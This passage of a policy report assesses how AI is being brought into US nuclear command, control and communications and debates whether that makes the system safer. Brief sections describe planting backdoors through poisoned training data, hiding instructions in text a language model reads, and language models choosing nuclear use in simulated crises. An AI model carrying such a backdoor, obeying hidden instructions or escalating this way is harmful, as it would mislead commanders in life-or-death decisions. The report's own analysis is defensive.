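| Analyzing intelligence | Machine learning, perhaps language models | In use elsewhere in the military; an aim at STRATCOM | Usually several people away |
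| Targeting analysis | Machine learning | Funded | Close, if it shapes the president's options |
| Predicting an enemy's reaction | Not specified | Suggested | Very close |
| Choosing a route for messages | Fixed rules and machine learning | Suggested | After the decision, but before the forces act |
| Watching networks for intruders | Machine learning | Under study; the sensors are funded | Usually distant |
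| Predicting equipment failures in NC3 | Machine learning | Suggested | Distant |
| Searching Minuteman III records | AI agent | Under study | Distant |

### Sensors and warning

The system's oldest automation is in attack warning, and it is also the closest to a nuclear decision. According to Hays, the computers of the 1950s air defense network turned radar data into aircraft tracks and helped direct interceptors. The missile-warning radars that followed automatically filtered out false echoes. By the 1970s the Defense Support Program was automatically recognizing the infrared signature of a missile plume. Mishra and Reiner describe present warning systems as also rule-based, with human operators validating the results.

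Machine learning could be used in this process to combine readings from several sensors. It would take in the brightness and movement of an infrared source, radar measurements and perhaps intelligence reports, and produce a track with a probability attached. Hays, citing a 2024 article from Space Systems Command, reports that the military is exploring this use of AI to separate real threats from space debris and reflected sunlight. He adds that the Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories in cluttered data. Neither example shows that a warning crew uses machine learning to judge an attack on North America.

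If crews did use it, someone would have to translate its probabilities into the "no", "medium" or "high" confidence that they report. In Blair's account, medium confidence is enough to start the call to the president. If the software gave a 40 percent probability of an attack, a 30 percent cutoff for medium confidence would start the call, but a 50 percent cutoff would not. Whoever chose the cutoff, which might look like a technical detail, would therefore be deciding when to alert the president.

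Mishra and Reiner's most specific example of AI in warning is Pathfinder, a NORAD program that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and other government sensors. These data were previously in separate systems, so operators could not see all of them together. Citing a 2021 press report, Mishra and Reiner say Pathfinder lets operators assess threats faster, and they present it as part of the system for detecting incoming nuclear weapons.

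That description probably overstates Pathfinder's role in missile warning. Commercial sensors are more useful for following aircraft than for detecting intercontinental missiles, and TWZ separately mentions AI tools that help monitor domestic airspace. Pathfinder is good evidence that NORAD uses AI to monitor airspace, which matters for nuclear warning because bombers and cruise missiles can carry nuclear weapons. But it provides little evidence about how crews would assess a missile attack.

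The Air Force also funds research on using machine learning to detect events from seismic and other signals, according to *Nuclear Delivery Systems Tech Exploration* on HigherGov, a commercial site that summarizes federal budget documents. The events are probably nuclear explosions, because the same program funds work on better estimates of explosive yield. Such software might help confirm a distant nuclear explosion, but it could not warn of a missile in flight. Seismic waves start only when something explodes, and they take more than ten minutes to travel 8,000 km. The summary does not connect the research to NC3.

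### Intelligence analysis

The military's use of AI is much better documented in intelligence. In 2017 the Defense Department started Project Maven to apply AI to images and other surveillance data. Such a program marks objects that resemble its training examples, such as vehicles or aircraft, and an analyst decides whether each identification is correct. More recently, *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for operations in Iran.

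Most of the evidence about AI at STRATCOM is statements of what the command aims to do. General Cotton told a CSIS audience in November 2024 that the command should use AI to save "terabytes of data that would otherwise hit the floor", meaning data that analysts never examine. He did not say which intelligence programs already used AI this way.

AI could still influence nuclear planning even if the NC3 budget contains no AI project. Suppose an AI program that screens images flags an empty garrison that normally holds mobile missiles. An analyst confirms that the launchers have left and enters the finding in a shared database, and a STRATCOM planner then changes an option that included the garrison as a target. At least two people have used their judgment, but the planner may not know that software selected the image from thousands of others, and the analyst would not see a garrison that the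 program missed.

Warning teams also combine sensor data with intelligence, so the same finding might affect how they interpret a possible launch. It would be one of several pieces of evidence, and would inform the president much less directly than the sensor reading.

### Planning and targeting

STRATCOM uses the Integrated Strategic Planning and Analysis Network (ISPAN) to plan nuclear operations. Newell's *Battle Management tests USSTRATCOM deterrence software* describes it as 17 applications, built by five contractors, that must work together to develop options for national leaders. DOT&E reported in 2012 that one part, the Mission Planning and Analysis System, handles planning for all US strategic nuclear forces and some conventional ones. The Air Force is also preparing a Strategic Mission Planning and Execution System for STRATCOM and may hold new competitions for some of its applications,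 according to Defense Daily's *USAF May Recompete Software Applications for STRATCOM System*.

Planning software of this kind needs the locations of targets, the status and range of the available weapons, and rules about timing and damage. It proposes a match between weapons and targets, which planners review and commanders approve. Ten weapons can be matched with ten targets in 3,628,800 ways (10!), but ordinary optimization software can find the best match without testing them all or learning from examples. Giving the president options in minutes instead of hours, as Cotton wants, may therefore not require machine learning. Much of the time saved might come from having current data in one place.

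There is some evidence of funding for machine learning. A STRATCOM research program supports AI and machine-learning "solutions for targeting and mission assurance analysis tools", according to HigherGov's *Command, Control, Communication, and Computers (C4)*. Mission assurance means keeping essential facilities and services working. A tool might use maps of power lines, cables and buildings to estimate which STRATCOM missions would stop if a flood disabled one substation. Staff could then buy a generator or arrange another route, which is far from making a launch decision.

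"Targeting" is harder to interpret. It could mean choosing aim points for nuclear weapons, but the rest of the project description deals mainly with risks to US systems and infrastructure. The budget summary is reasonable evidence that STRATCOM has sought AI for targeting analysis, but only weak evidence that AI now helps write nuclear war plans.

The sums are also small. The Air Force requested $15.7 million in fiscal 2026 for the whole budget line, which includes engineering studies and other work, and HigherGov gives no separate figure for AI. The request is about 0.1 percent of the $14.1 billion that CBO counted for NC3 in the 2025 request. The line received $39.6 million in fiscal 2025, but the difference does not prove that the department cut its own plans, because Congress had added money for some of the projects.

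Cotton's written testimony of March 26, 2025, which Hays quotes, suggests that the work was at an early stage. Cotton wrote that STRATCOM "requires data scientists with expertise in AI" and could use its digital engineering tools to "bridge the gap" toward adopting AI in the nuclear systems architecture. This suggests that STRATCOM was probably not running a mature AI planning system, although some tools may have been further along than others. Cotton also repeated the full 2022 promise of a human in the loop.

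Some proposals would use AI closer to the president's decision. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* recommends models that predict how an adversary would respond, as one input for commanders. Hays describes similar software that would simulate an enemy's reactions during a crisis and point out options that staff had missed. He also suggests using AI after an attack to combine satellite, radar and intelligence data into an estimate of which forces survived.

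How thoroughly staff could check these outputs would depend on the crisis. Shanahan notes that leaders might have only minutes when considering a launch on warning, but days or weeks in other situations. Staff with days to work could compare a predicted reaction with the views of regional specialists, but a commander with only minutes would have to accept the prediction, reject it or leave it out of the briefing.

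### Routing messages

Major General Neuman has proposed that AI should choose the fastest and most secure path for a message. The software would have to estimate the condition of each link, then find the best path through the network. Mishra and Reiner list pathfinding algorithms among fixed-rule systems, so only the estimates would need machine learning. A machine learning model could make them by comparing current delays, errors and signal strengths with past examples of jamming or intrusion.

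Suppose a message can take either of two paths, and every link fails independently of the others. The first path has three links, with 95, 90 and 99 percent chances of working, so the message has about an 85 percent chance of getting through (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.99). The second path has two links, with 92 and 90 percent chances of working, which give about 83 percent. The software would choose the first path. But if both paths were free, sending the message along both would raise the chance to about 97 percent.

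A launch order is short enough to send by many routes at once, which is a good reason not to let software pick just one. Routing software would be more useful for voice conferences and large files, since duplicating that traffic would use up scarce capacity. In those cases the software's choice of route might take effect without anyone reviewing it, because links can fail faster than an operator can compare them.

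Neuman was describing how he imagined the system working, so this use is only a suggestion. A related conventional program, the Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System, uses AI and resilient networks to pass data quickly from sensors to weapons, but Hays says the service has not formally made it part of nuclear operations. HigherGov's summaries of Air Force NC3 research mention work on alternative communication paths but not the use of AI to choose among them.

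### Watching for intruders

Public evidence of recent progress is strongest for network defense, though still limited. The software analyzes a network's activity logs and lists suspicious events. Analysts or specialist cyber teams then investigate and decide whether to disconnect a machine or block a user.

Congress has added money for an NC3 Network Sensor Demonstration, according to HigherGov. The money covers pilot projects, sensors, analysis software and training. It also covers the "exploration" of AI and machine learning, so the AI is best graded as under study. STRATCOM also says that it uses data to detect intrusions. That could involve machine learning, but it could also mean fixed rules, such as reporting any login from an unknown machine.

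Scharre and Depp offer stronger support, naming NC3 cybersecurity as an area where work on AI has continued. But they identify no particular program, so outsiders cannot tell whether defenders depend on AI every day or are still testing it.

The benefit would come mainly from sorting alarms. In the earlier example, monitoring software raised 100 false alarms a day. If a machine-learning program ranked each day's alarms and placed 95 percent of real intrusions in the top ten, analysts could catch those intrusions while reading about a tenth as many alarms. They might use the time saved to check a sample of the other alarms.

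This work usually has little direct bearing on nuclear decisions. An exception would be an alarm about a warning network during an apparent attack, which might lead the NORAD commander to lower his confidence in the data. Software that automatically blocked a user would also have a more direct effect than software that only alerted an analyst. Hays reports that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, is developing autonomous agents to defend essential military networks, but he mentions no plan to install them in NC3.

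### Maintenance and logistics

The Air Force's search for an AI tool to manage Minuteman III data is the most detailed public example of planned AI in the nuclear forces. In a request for information of July 24, 2026, the Air Force told companies that the missile program keeps important data in "approximately 60 disparate and disconnected systems", according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force seeks AI tool to help manage Minuteman III ICBM sustainment* (2026). Some of the data is on local hard drives, and staff have to gather records by hand for tasks such as working out when parts may need replacing.

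The Air Force wants an AI agent that would present design drawings, maintenance data and other records through a "single, unified interface." An engineer might ask which silos contain a pump past its expected life and how many spares are left. The agent would search the relevant systems and display the combined results in near-real time. The engineer would then order a part or schedule an inspection. Software that can take such a question in ordinary English would probably use a language model, but Breaking Defense does not specify the technology.

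A single interface also makes technical sense because connecting 60 systems to it takes 60 links, while linking every pair directly would take 1,770. Making the records agree is harder, for example when two offices use different names for the same pump. Earlier attempts to build a central digital system for the missile failed because of "a range of challenges", which the Air Force did not explain.

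The initial phase would cover controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, and the Air Force might later add data classified as secret. Nuclear war plans normally carry a higher classification, so even the larger version should not need to hold them. Breaking Defense found no role for the tool in launching or operating missiles. Maintenance is part of force management, one of the five functions of NC3, but a wrong answer from the tool would most likely lead to an unnecessary or missed repair. A missed repair could put a missile out of action, though a technician would have many chances to notice the problem before anyone needed to launch it.

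A request for information doesn't commit the Air Force to buying anything, so the agent is still under study. A separate $31 million contract with Air, a company formerly called Govini, is firmer evidence of spending on data tools for the missile force. The company says it will give the Air Force a single view of its suppliers and identify current and future shortages. Breaking Defense could not establish how Air's platform might work with the proposed agent, and the company's quoted description of the work does not mention AI.

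Evidence for predictive maintenance of NC3 equipment itself is weaker. Colonel Rose suggested it in 2025. Mishra and Reiner list it among current uses, but their detailed example is Army research on battlefield machine learning, not a nuclear radio or satellite terminal. HigherGov's *NC3 Integration* lists both "predictive assessments" and reports on the health of Air Force NC3 equipment, under a budget line for which the service requested $40.1 million in fiscal 2026.

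A program can be called "predictive" without using AI. If five of 100 similar power supplies have failed each year, a planner needs only arithmetic to decide to order five spares. Machine learning would be worth using if it could predict which five would fail from their temperatures, voltages and repair histories. HigherGov does not say that the Air Force is attempting this for NC3.

### Is nuclear AI a priority?

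Pressure to adopt AI has grown across the department. On April 22, 2026, Air Force Materiel Command announced data and AI strategies for making the Department of the Air Force an "AI-first force." In the *DAF AI Strategy*, officials expect AI to improve maintenance schedules, intelligence analysis and decision-support tools. The Department of the Air Force owns most NC3 equipment, but its strategy sets only a general direction and does not show that any particular nuclear system has received AI.

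STRATCOM also describes AI in stronger terms than before. Cotton wrote in 2025 about bridging a gap, and the command now calls AI "integral" to its mission. This suggests that the command is using AI more, or at least wants to. But its mission includes intelligence, office work and conventional planning, and AI could be integral to those without being used to handle warnings or orders.

In June 2026, Scharre and Depp judged that integrating AI into nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" for the Defense Department, which was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and back-office work. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* likewise argues that militaries are adopting AI quickly but not for nuclear decisions.

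Mishra and Reiner argue that AI's integration with NC3 is "gaining momentum" because the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review did not mention AI, while Cotton's 2025 testimony called for its use. Their comparison is good evidence that officials have become more willing to talk about AI, but it reveals little about how much software they have installed. In 2018 the department already planned to use new technology for data analysis and displays, without calling it AI.

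The two judgments are partly compatible, since the use of AI in nuclear systems could be growing from a low level while the department puts most of its effort elsewhere. The public evidence fits Scharre and Depp's account better. The clearest nuclear examples are a small research line, a cyber demonstration and a request for a maintenance tool, while the military has already used AI to support operations in Iran. Scharre and Depp's assessment is also nine months more recent than Mishra and Reiner's.

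AI could reach NC3 quickly even if nuclear projects are a low priority, because most NC3 systems also serve conventional forces. A tool bought to speed up ordinary intelligence work could reach nuclear planners without a separate program. On the other hand, Scharre (2026) wrote in March that the main obstacles to AI in the department are bureaucracy, slow purchasing and military cultures that resist change. NC3 has plenty of bureaucracy and slow purchasing, as the history of its satellites and terminals shows.

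### What outsiders cannot see

Budget documents leave out some of the most relevant work. The Air Force keeps details of certain technical efforts at higher classification levels, according to HigherGov's *NC3 Advanced Concepts*, and uses classified contracts for some NC3 integration. STRATCOM's research line also includes a classified project on distributed command and control. Any or none of this work might involve AI.

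The public record therefore does not show which algorithms run in the warning centers, how often they make mistakes in tests, or how much of the underlying data a commander sees. Cotton's written rules for AI at STRATCOM are not public either. Those rules might show, for example, whether staff may use a language model to summarize an intelligence report for a nuclear planner.

Even a complete list of AI contracts would miss some changes, because contractors regularly update the software in existing systems. They could replace a fixed rule with a machine-learning model in one of those updates, under an existing contract and with no new budget line.

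## Does adding AI make the system safer or more dangerous?

Adding AI could make the system safer or more dangerous, depending on what the software does and whether crews can check its output against a source that doesn't rely on it. Supporters and critics mostly agree that AI can help with maintenance and must not order a launch. They disagree about other uses, especially warning, war planning and advice to the president. Most of the evidence comes from analogies and from accidents with conventional weapons, because test results for AI in nuclear warning centers are not public.

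### The case for AI

Sarah Mineiro, a space and defense specialist who used to work at the Pentagon, argued in CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* (2025) for allowing AI almost everywhere in NC3 except in the automated release of weapons. She admitted to exaggerating a little for the debate.

She first argues that sensors and intelligence agencies can produce petabytes (millions of gigabytes) of data, far more than any staff can read. Software can classify objects and calculate flight paths, which leaves people free to think about what the results mean.

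Better sorting could also reduce false alarms. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, suggests comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. AI could also monitor the sensors for odd readings that point to a fault. Equipment faults have caused false warnings before, including a failed computer chip in 1980.

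Mineiro's second argument is that faster processing could give the president more time to decide. An intercontinental missile takes about 25 to 30 minutes to arrive. In Blair's timeline, crews have about three of those minutes to assess the first detection, and the president has about six to decide. If software halved the crews' time and the president got the time saved, he would have seven and a half minutes, a quarter more.

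AI might also catch human mistakes. Mineiro's opponent, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cited a 2007 incident as a reason to doubt that the military could handle AI safely. The Air Force had lost track of six nuclear missiles for 36 hours and flown them from North Dakota to Louisiana. The debate's discussant, Chris Andrews, replied that an automatic reminder to check the weapons would have been useful, and Scharre agreed that such simple checks could help.

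Austin Long, a former Pentagon official now at MIT, judges the risk of an AI false alarm "likely modest" compared with the risk in the present semi-automated system, which AI would replace. In an essay for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), he points out that computers already process most infrared and radar warning data. This is the right comparison, but Long gives no error rates for either system.

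Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control at the State Department, calls the idea of keeping AI out of NC3 altogether "profoundly wrong" in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. He expects AI to bring large benefits for early warning, but would not let it decide whether to use nuclear weapons. While working at the White House in 2021, he proposed that the United States promise not to let AI make that decision.

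### Few real attacks to learn from

Scharre's main objection is that machine learning performs badly in situations unlike its training examples, and nobody has examples of a nuclear missile attack. A program might work well for years, earn the crews' trust and then fail in the first real crisis. Mishra and Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, who expect AI to bring large benefits, also list scarce military data among its limits.

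The objection is stronger for some uses than for others. Missile tests and space launches provide many recordings of rocket plumes, so engineers can train a program to recognize a launch and measure how often it is wrong. They have no such record of a whole attack, with many missiles in flight, jammed satellites and false reports. Similarly, Scharre would let AI identify mobile missile launchers in images, but he called AI that predicts a surprise attack a "terrible application."

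Scharre's best-known example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty during the false satellite warning of 1983. The system reported five American missiles. Petrov doubted the United States would start a war with only five, and he knew the satellites were new and might not work properly. He reported a malfunction. Scharre argues that an AI program would have lacked this background knowledge and done whatever its training had prepared it to do.

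Supporters of adding AI can also cite this case, because the false warning came from a machine that probably mistook sunlight for missiles, and better software might have avoided the mistake. But Petrov's judgment would still have been valuable if that software had failed in some other way.

### Confident errors and tampering

Language models can also present false statements as fluently and confidently as true ones, a problem that the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* calls "confabulation." A warning officer would notice a blank sensor feed but might miss one invented sentence in a well-written summary.

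An enemy could also cause errors deliberately. An attacker could slip false examples into the training data to create a "backdoor", which lets the program behave normally until it meets a particular signal. Scharre warned that such a program might pass ordinary tests. Attackers can also hide instructions in text that a language model will read. Conventional software can contain backdoors too, but engineers can inspect its code line by line. They have no equally reliable way to trace an answer through the trillions of connections in a large neural network.

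### How one shared error can defeat two sensors

Dual phenomenology protects against false alarms only while the infrared and radar data stay independent, so using one AI program to process both could weaken that protection. The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate this.

Suppose each sensor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of raising a false alarm on a given occasion. If the sensors are independent, both do so together 1 time in 1,000,000 (0.001 × 0.001). Now suppose one AI program processes both sets of data before crews compare them, and 1 time in 10,000 it creates the same false attack in both. The chance of a joint false alarm becomes

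0.0001 + (0.9999 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.000101,

or about 1 in 9,900. The AI program is ten times as reliable as either sensor, yet joint false alarms are now about a hundred times as common. Better sensors would hardly help, because nearly all the joint false alarms come from the shared program.

The table shows how the result changes with different arrangements. Where crews catch errors, it assumes that they catch only the AI program's errors.

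| Arrangement | Chance that both channels show a false attack | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 in 1,000,000 | Same |
| One AI program processes both channels | 1 in 9,900 | 101 times |
| One program processes both; crews catch half its errors | 1 in 19,600 | 51 times |
| One program processes both; crews catch nine-tenths of its errors | 1 in 91,000 | 11 times |
| AI processes only the infrared channel | 1 in 909,000 | 1.1 times |
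| AI processes only the infrared channel and removes nine-tenths of that sensor's false alarms | 1 in 5,000,000 | One-fifth |

The simplest protection is to keep one channel free of the AI program. In the last row, AI makes joint false alarms five times less likely because the radar data never pass through the program. Designers could also let crews compare the two sensors first, then use the AI program as a third check. If both channels need AI, different teams could build separate programs from different data, although the two programs could still share a weakness.

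Hays also warns that faster processing could lead crews to act before independent sensors have confirmed the first report. The calculation covers only false alarms, but a shared program could equally hide a real attack from both channels.

### Will people overrule the machine?

Even if crews catch nine-tenths of the AI program's errors, joint false alarms are still 11 times as common as before, and real crews might catch fewer errors than that. People often trust a machine's answer more than they should, a tendency called automation bias. In 2003, the highly automated Patriot air defense system shot down two friendly aircraft. Scharre said that its operators were nominally in control but did not understand what the system was doing.

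Hays also cites the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, but this case is weaker evidence of automation bias. The US military's investigation found that the ship's computer had correctly shown the airliner climbing, while crew members under stress reported that it was descending. Both sides of the AI debate can use the case, because it shows how badly people can misread accurate data when they have only minutes.

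The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) describes a February 2025 workshop where participants noted research in which people followed a machine's instructions despite obvious reasons not to. The participants also worried that staff would lose skills they no longer practiced. A warning officer who has spent years approving correct AI assessments may be poorly prepared to spot a wrong one.

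Mineiro answered that AI is only a tool and that the person who makes the decision remains accountable. The moderator, Heather Williams, then asked whether investigators could always trace who was responsible if AI had supplied some of the information behind a mistake. Mineiro replied, "No. You would not." The country would know which president gave the order, but it might not know who or what had misled him.

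### Advice that shapes the decision

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who once led Project Maven, thinks the debate pays too much attention to the launch decision. He believes the danger of automating a launch is well understood and the practice is relatively easy to prohibit, although he considers formal international agreements on it unlikely in the near term. He worries more that AI in many other systems will give leaders "false confidence" in what they know. For example, an image program might misidentify a vehicle, a language model might repeat the mistake in an intelligence summary, and a planner might then treat the summary as confirmation of the image.

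Some of those systems lie outside NC3, so a nuclear commander might not know that AI had influenced the briefing. Shanahan worries that errors could spread through connected systems faster than people notice them, and that no existing simulation can reproduce the whole nuclear command system in a crisis. Human analysts also pass on mistakes, and he doesn't claim that every AI error would be new or serious.

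Agahi cites the war with Iran as a warning about unverified intelligence. On February 28, 2026, a strike on a school in Minab killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The US military used AI to help identify targets in that war, but that alone doesn't show that AI selected the school.

Long describes how a decision aid could gradually become an adviser. The president's aide now carries printed options. A tablet could show the same pages, then add links to databases, then offer information the president seemed to want but hadn't asked for, and finally recommend a course of action. Long thinks each step might be reasonable but probably adds risk. None of these steps takes the decision away from the president, so a rule requiring him to make it would not prevent any of them.

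AI could also fail to give leaders the extra time it is supposed to provide. Participants in the 2025 workshop warned that quick analysis might encourage quick decisions and speed up a conflict. At a second meeting, in February 2026, one panelist argued that delay can calm a crisis because it leaves time for diplomacy. In the earlier example, the president gains a minute and a half only if his advisers don't respond to the faster report by asking him to decide sooner.

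### Predicting an enemy's reaction

Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation wants AI to do something that Scharre would probably reject. In an August 2026 article, first published by RealClearDefense, he proposes a model of how Chinese leaders make decisions. The military would give it profiles of the leaders, their presumed aims, the forces on each side and how much each side has at stake. As a made-up example, Peters imagines that the United States has destroyed a naval base on Hainan island with conventional weapons. The model then estimates China's response:

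- 68 percent: large conventional attacks on US bases in Guam and Japan
- 20 percent: no response
- 10 percent: a nuclear attack on the US base in Guam
- 2 percent: a nuclear attack on Hawaii.

Commanders would still make the decision. Peters argues that if AI predicts enemy reactions better than people do, it would be "irresponsible not to use" it.

It is hard to find out whether it does. If the true chance of an attack on Hawaii were 2 percent, ten such crises would pass without an attack about 82 percent of the time, and if it were 10 percent, about 35 percent of the time. Ten crises would therefore be little evidence of which figure was right, and history offers no close match for the crisis Peters describes. Human experts have the same problem, but a commander may be more likely to mistake a figure such as 68 percent for a measurement than to mistake an expert's hunch for one.

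Peters himself cites a King's College London study in which AI used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated conflicts. This is probably the early 2026 experiment, described in the Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, in which three language models played national leaders. The result suggests that a general-purpose model might overestimate an enemy's willingness to use nuclear weapons, but it doesn't refute Peters's proposal, because playing a leader in a game is different from predicting what a real one will do.

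A more modest approach is to use models to find possibilities that planners have missed. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the London think tank RUSI, a researcher describes running hundreds of simulated crises to study how they escalate, and writes, "The goal is not prediction. It is exploration." Planners can examine an unexpected path to war without assuming that the model can estimate how likely it is.

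### How rivals might respond

Even a reliable AI system could increase the danger if it frightened an opponent. Shanahan warns that software that can track mobile missiles and submarines could make a country doubt that its forces would survive a first strike. That country might then be tempted to fire early. Rivals might also assume the worst about each other's systems, for example that warning sensors can trigger a launch automatically.

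Some governments might see an advantage in automation. Long notes that the Soviet Union built Perimetr, a semi-automated system that could allow a nuclear launch without further action by Soviet leaders once they had switched it on and certain conditions were met. Leaders who fear sudden death and don't trust their generals might want an AI version. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. A more effective threat could still be more dangerous if the automated system made a mistake.

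### Ranking uses by risk

Several specialists have tried to replace the general question with a ranking of uses. The table compares three rankings.

| Use | Hays | Long, for the Federation of American Scientists | 2025 workshop of the Federation of American Scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance and logistics | Low | Low | Low |
| Processing warning data | Low for routine monitoring; high if opaque software drives a launch decision | Modest | Low for older, rule-based AI |
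| Routing messages | Medium | Lower end | Not ranked |
| Planning and targeting | Medium | Lower end | Higher |
| Advice during a crisis | High if leaders treat it as authoritative | Rises as the software does more | Higher |
| Launch without human approval | High | Extreme | Off limits |

The rankings agree at the top and bottom but differ on planning. Long notes that machine learning already helps process the satellite images used in targeting, and thinks it may prevent mistakes like the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Workshop participants worried that planning software would need large amounts of accurate data about enemy forces. Both may be right, but about different tasks, since it is easier to check a building's location than to judge what an enemy will do if the building is destroyed.

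### Proposed safeguards and their status

The Federation of American Scientists' undated memo proposes a standard risk assessment for AI in NC3, so that officials would judge a maintenance tool less strictly than a warning tool. STRATCOM, DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) and three other offices would write the assessment, and STRATCOM and the Pentagon's chief AI office would carry it out. The memo also recommends giving DARPA and the AI office seats on the Nuclear Weapons Council, which coordinates nuclear programs between the Defense and Energy departments. There is no public sign that the government has adopted either idea.

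The memo's second proposal is testing. It recommends simulated attacks on the software, and trials with tired, distracted or pressured operators to measure how people and AI perform together. To show with 95 percent confidence that a program errs less than 1 time in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 realistic trials without an error. The federation's 2026 report still presents a special testing program for nuclear AI as something for the government to build.

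Other proposals would stop AI from moving closer to a launch decision. The 2026 report recommends "firebreaks", which would require new review, tests and permission before anyone used a tool approved for maintenance for warning or planning. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* uses the same word for automatic blocks in command systems that would stop AI from taking actions that lead to nuclear escalation. Shanahan would require staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. None of these proposals appears in the public US rules.

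The 2025 workshop report went too far in stating that the government had no guidance on AI in NC3. The Biden administration's 2024 framework was still in force, and General Cotton had written rules for STRATCOM. The public record does support the participants' narrower claim that they knew of no process or metrics for judging a proposed use. President Trump's 2026 memorandum, which replaced the Biden guidance, doesn't rank nuclear uses by risk.

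The workshop report also recommends comparing AI with other ways to achieve the same aim. If the aim is to give the president more time, a policy of waiting until warheads land would add more than any software could, although the United States might lose many of its silo-based missiles.

Independent channels are the only safeguard the United States already has in some form, through dual phenomenology, but no published rule forbids a single AI program from processing data from both types of sensor.
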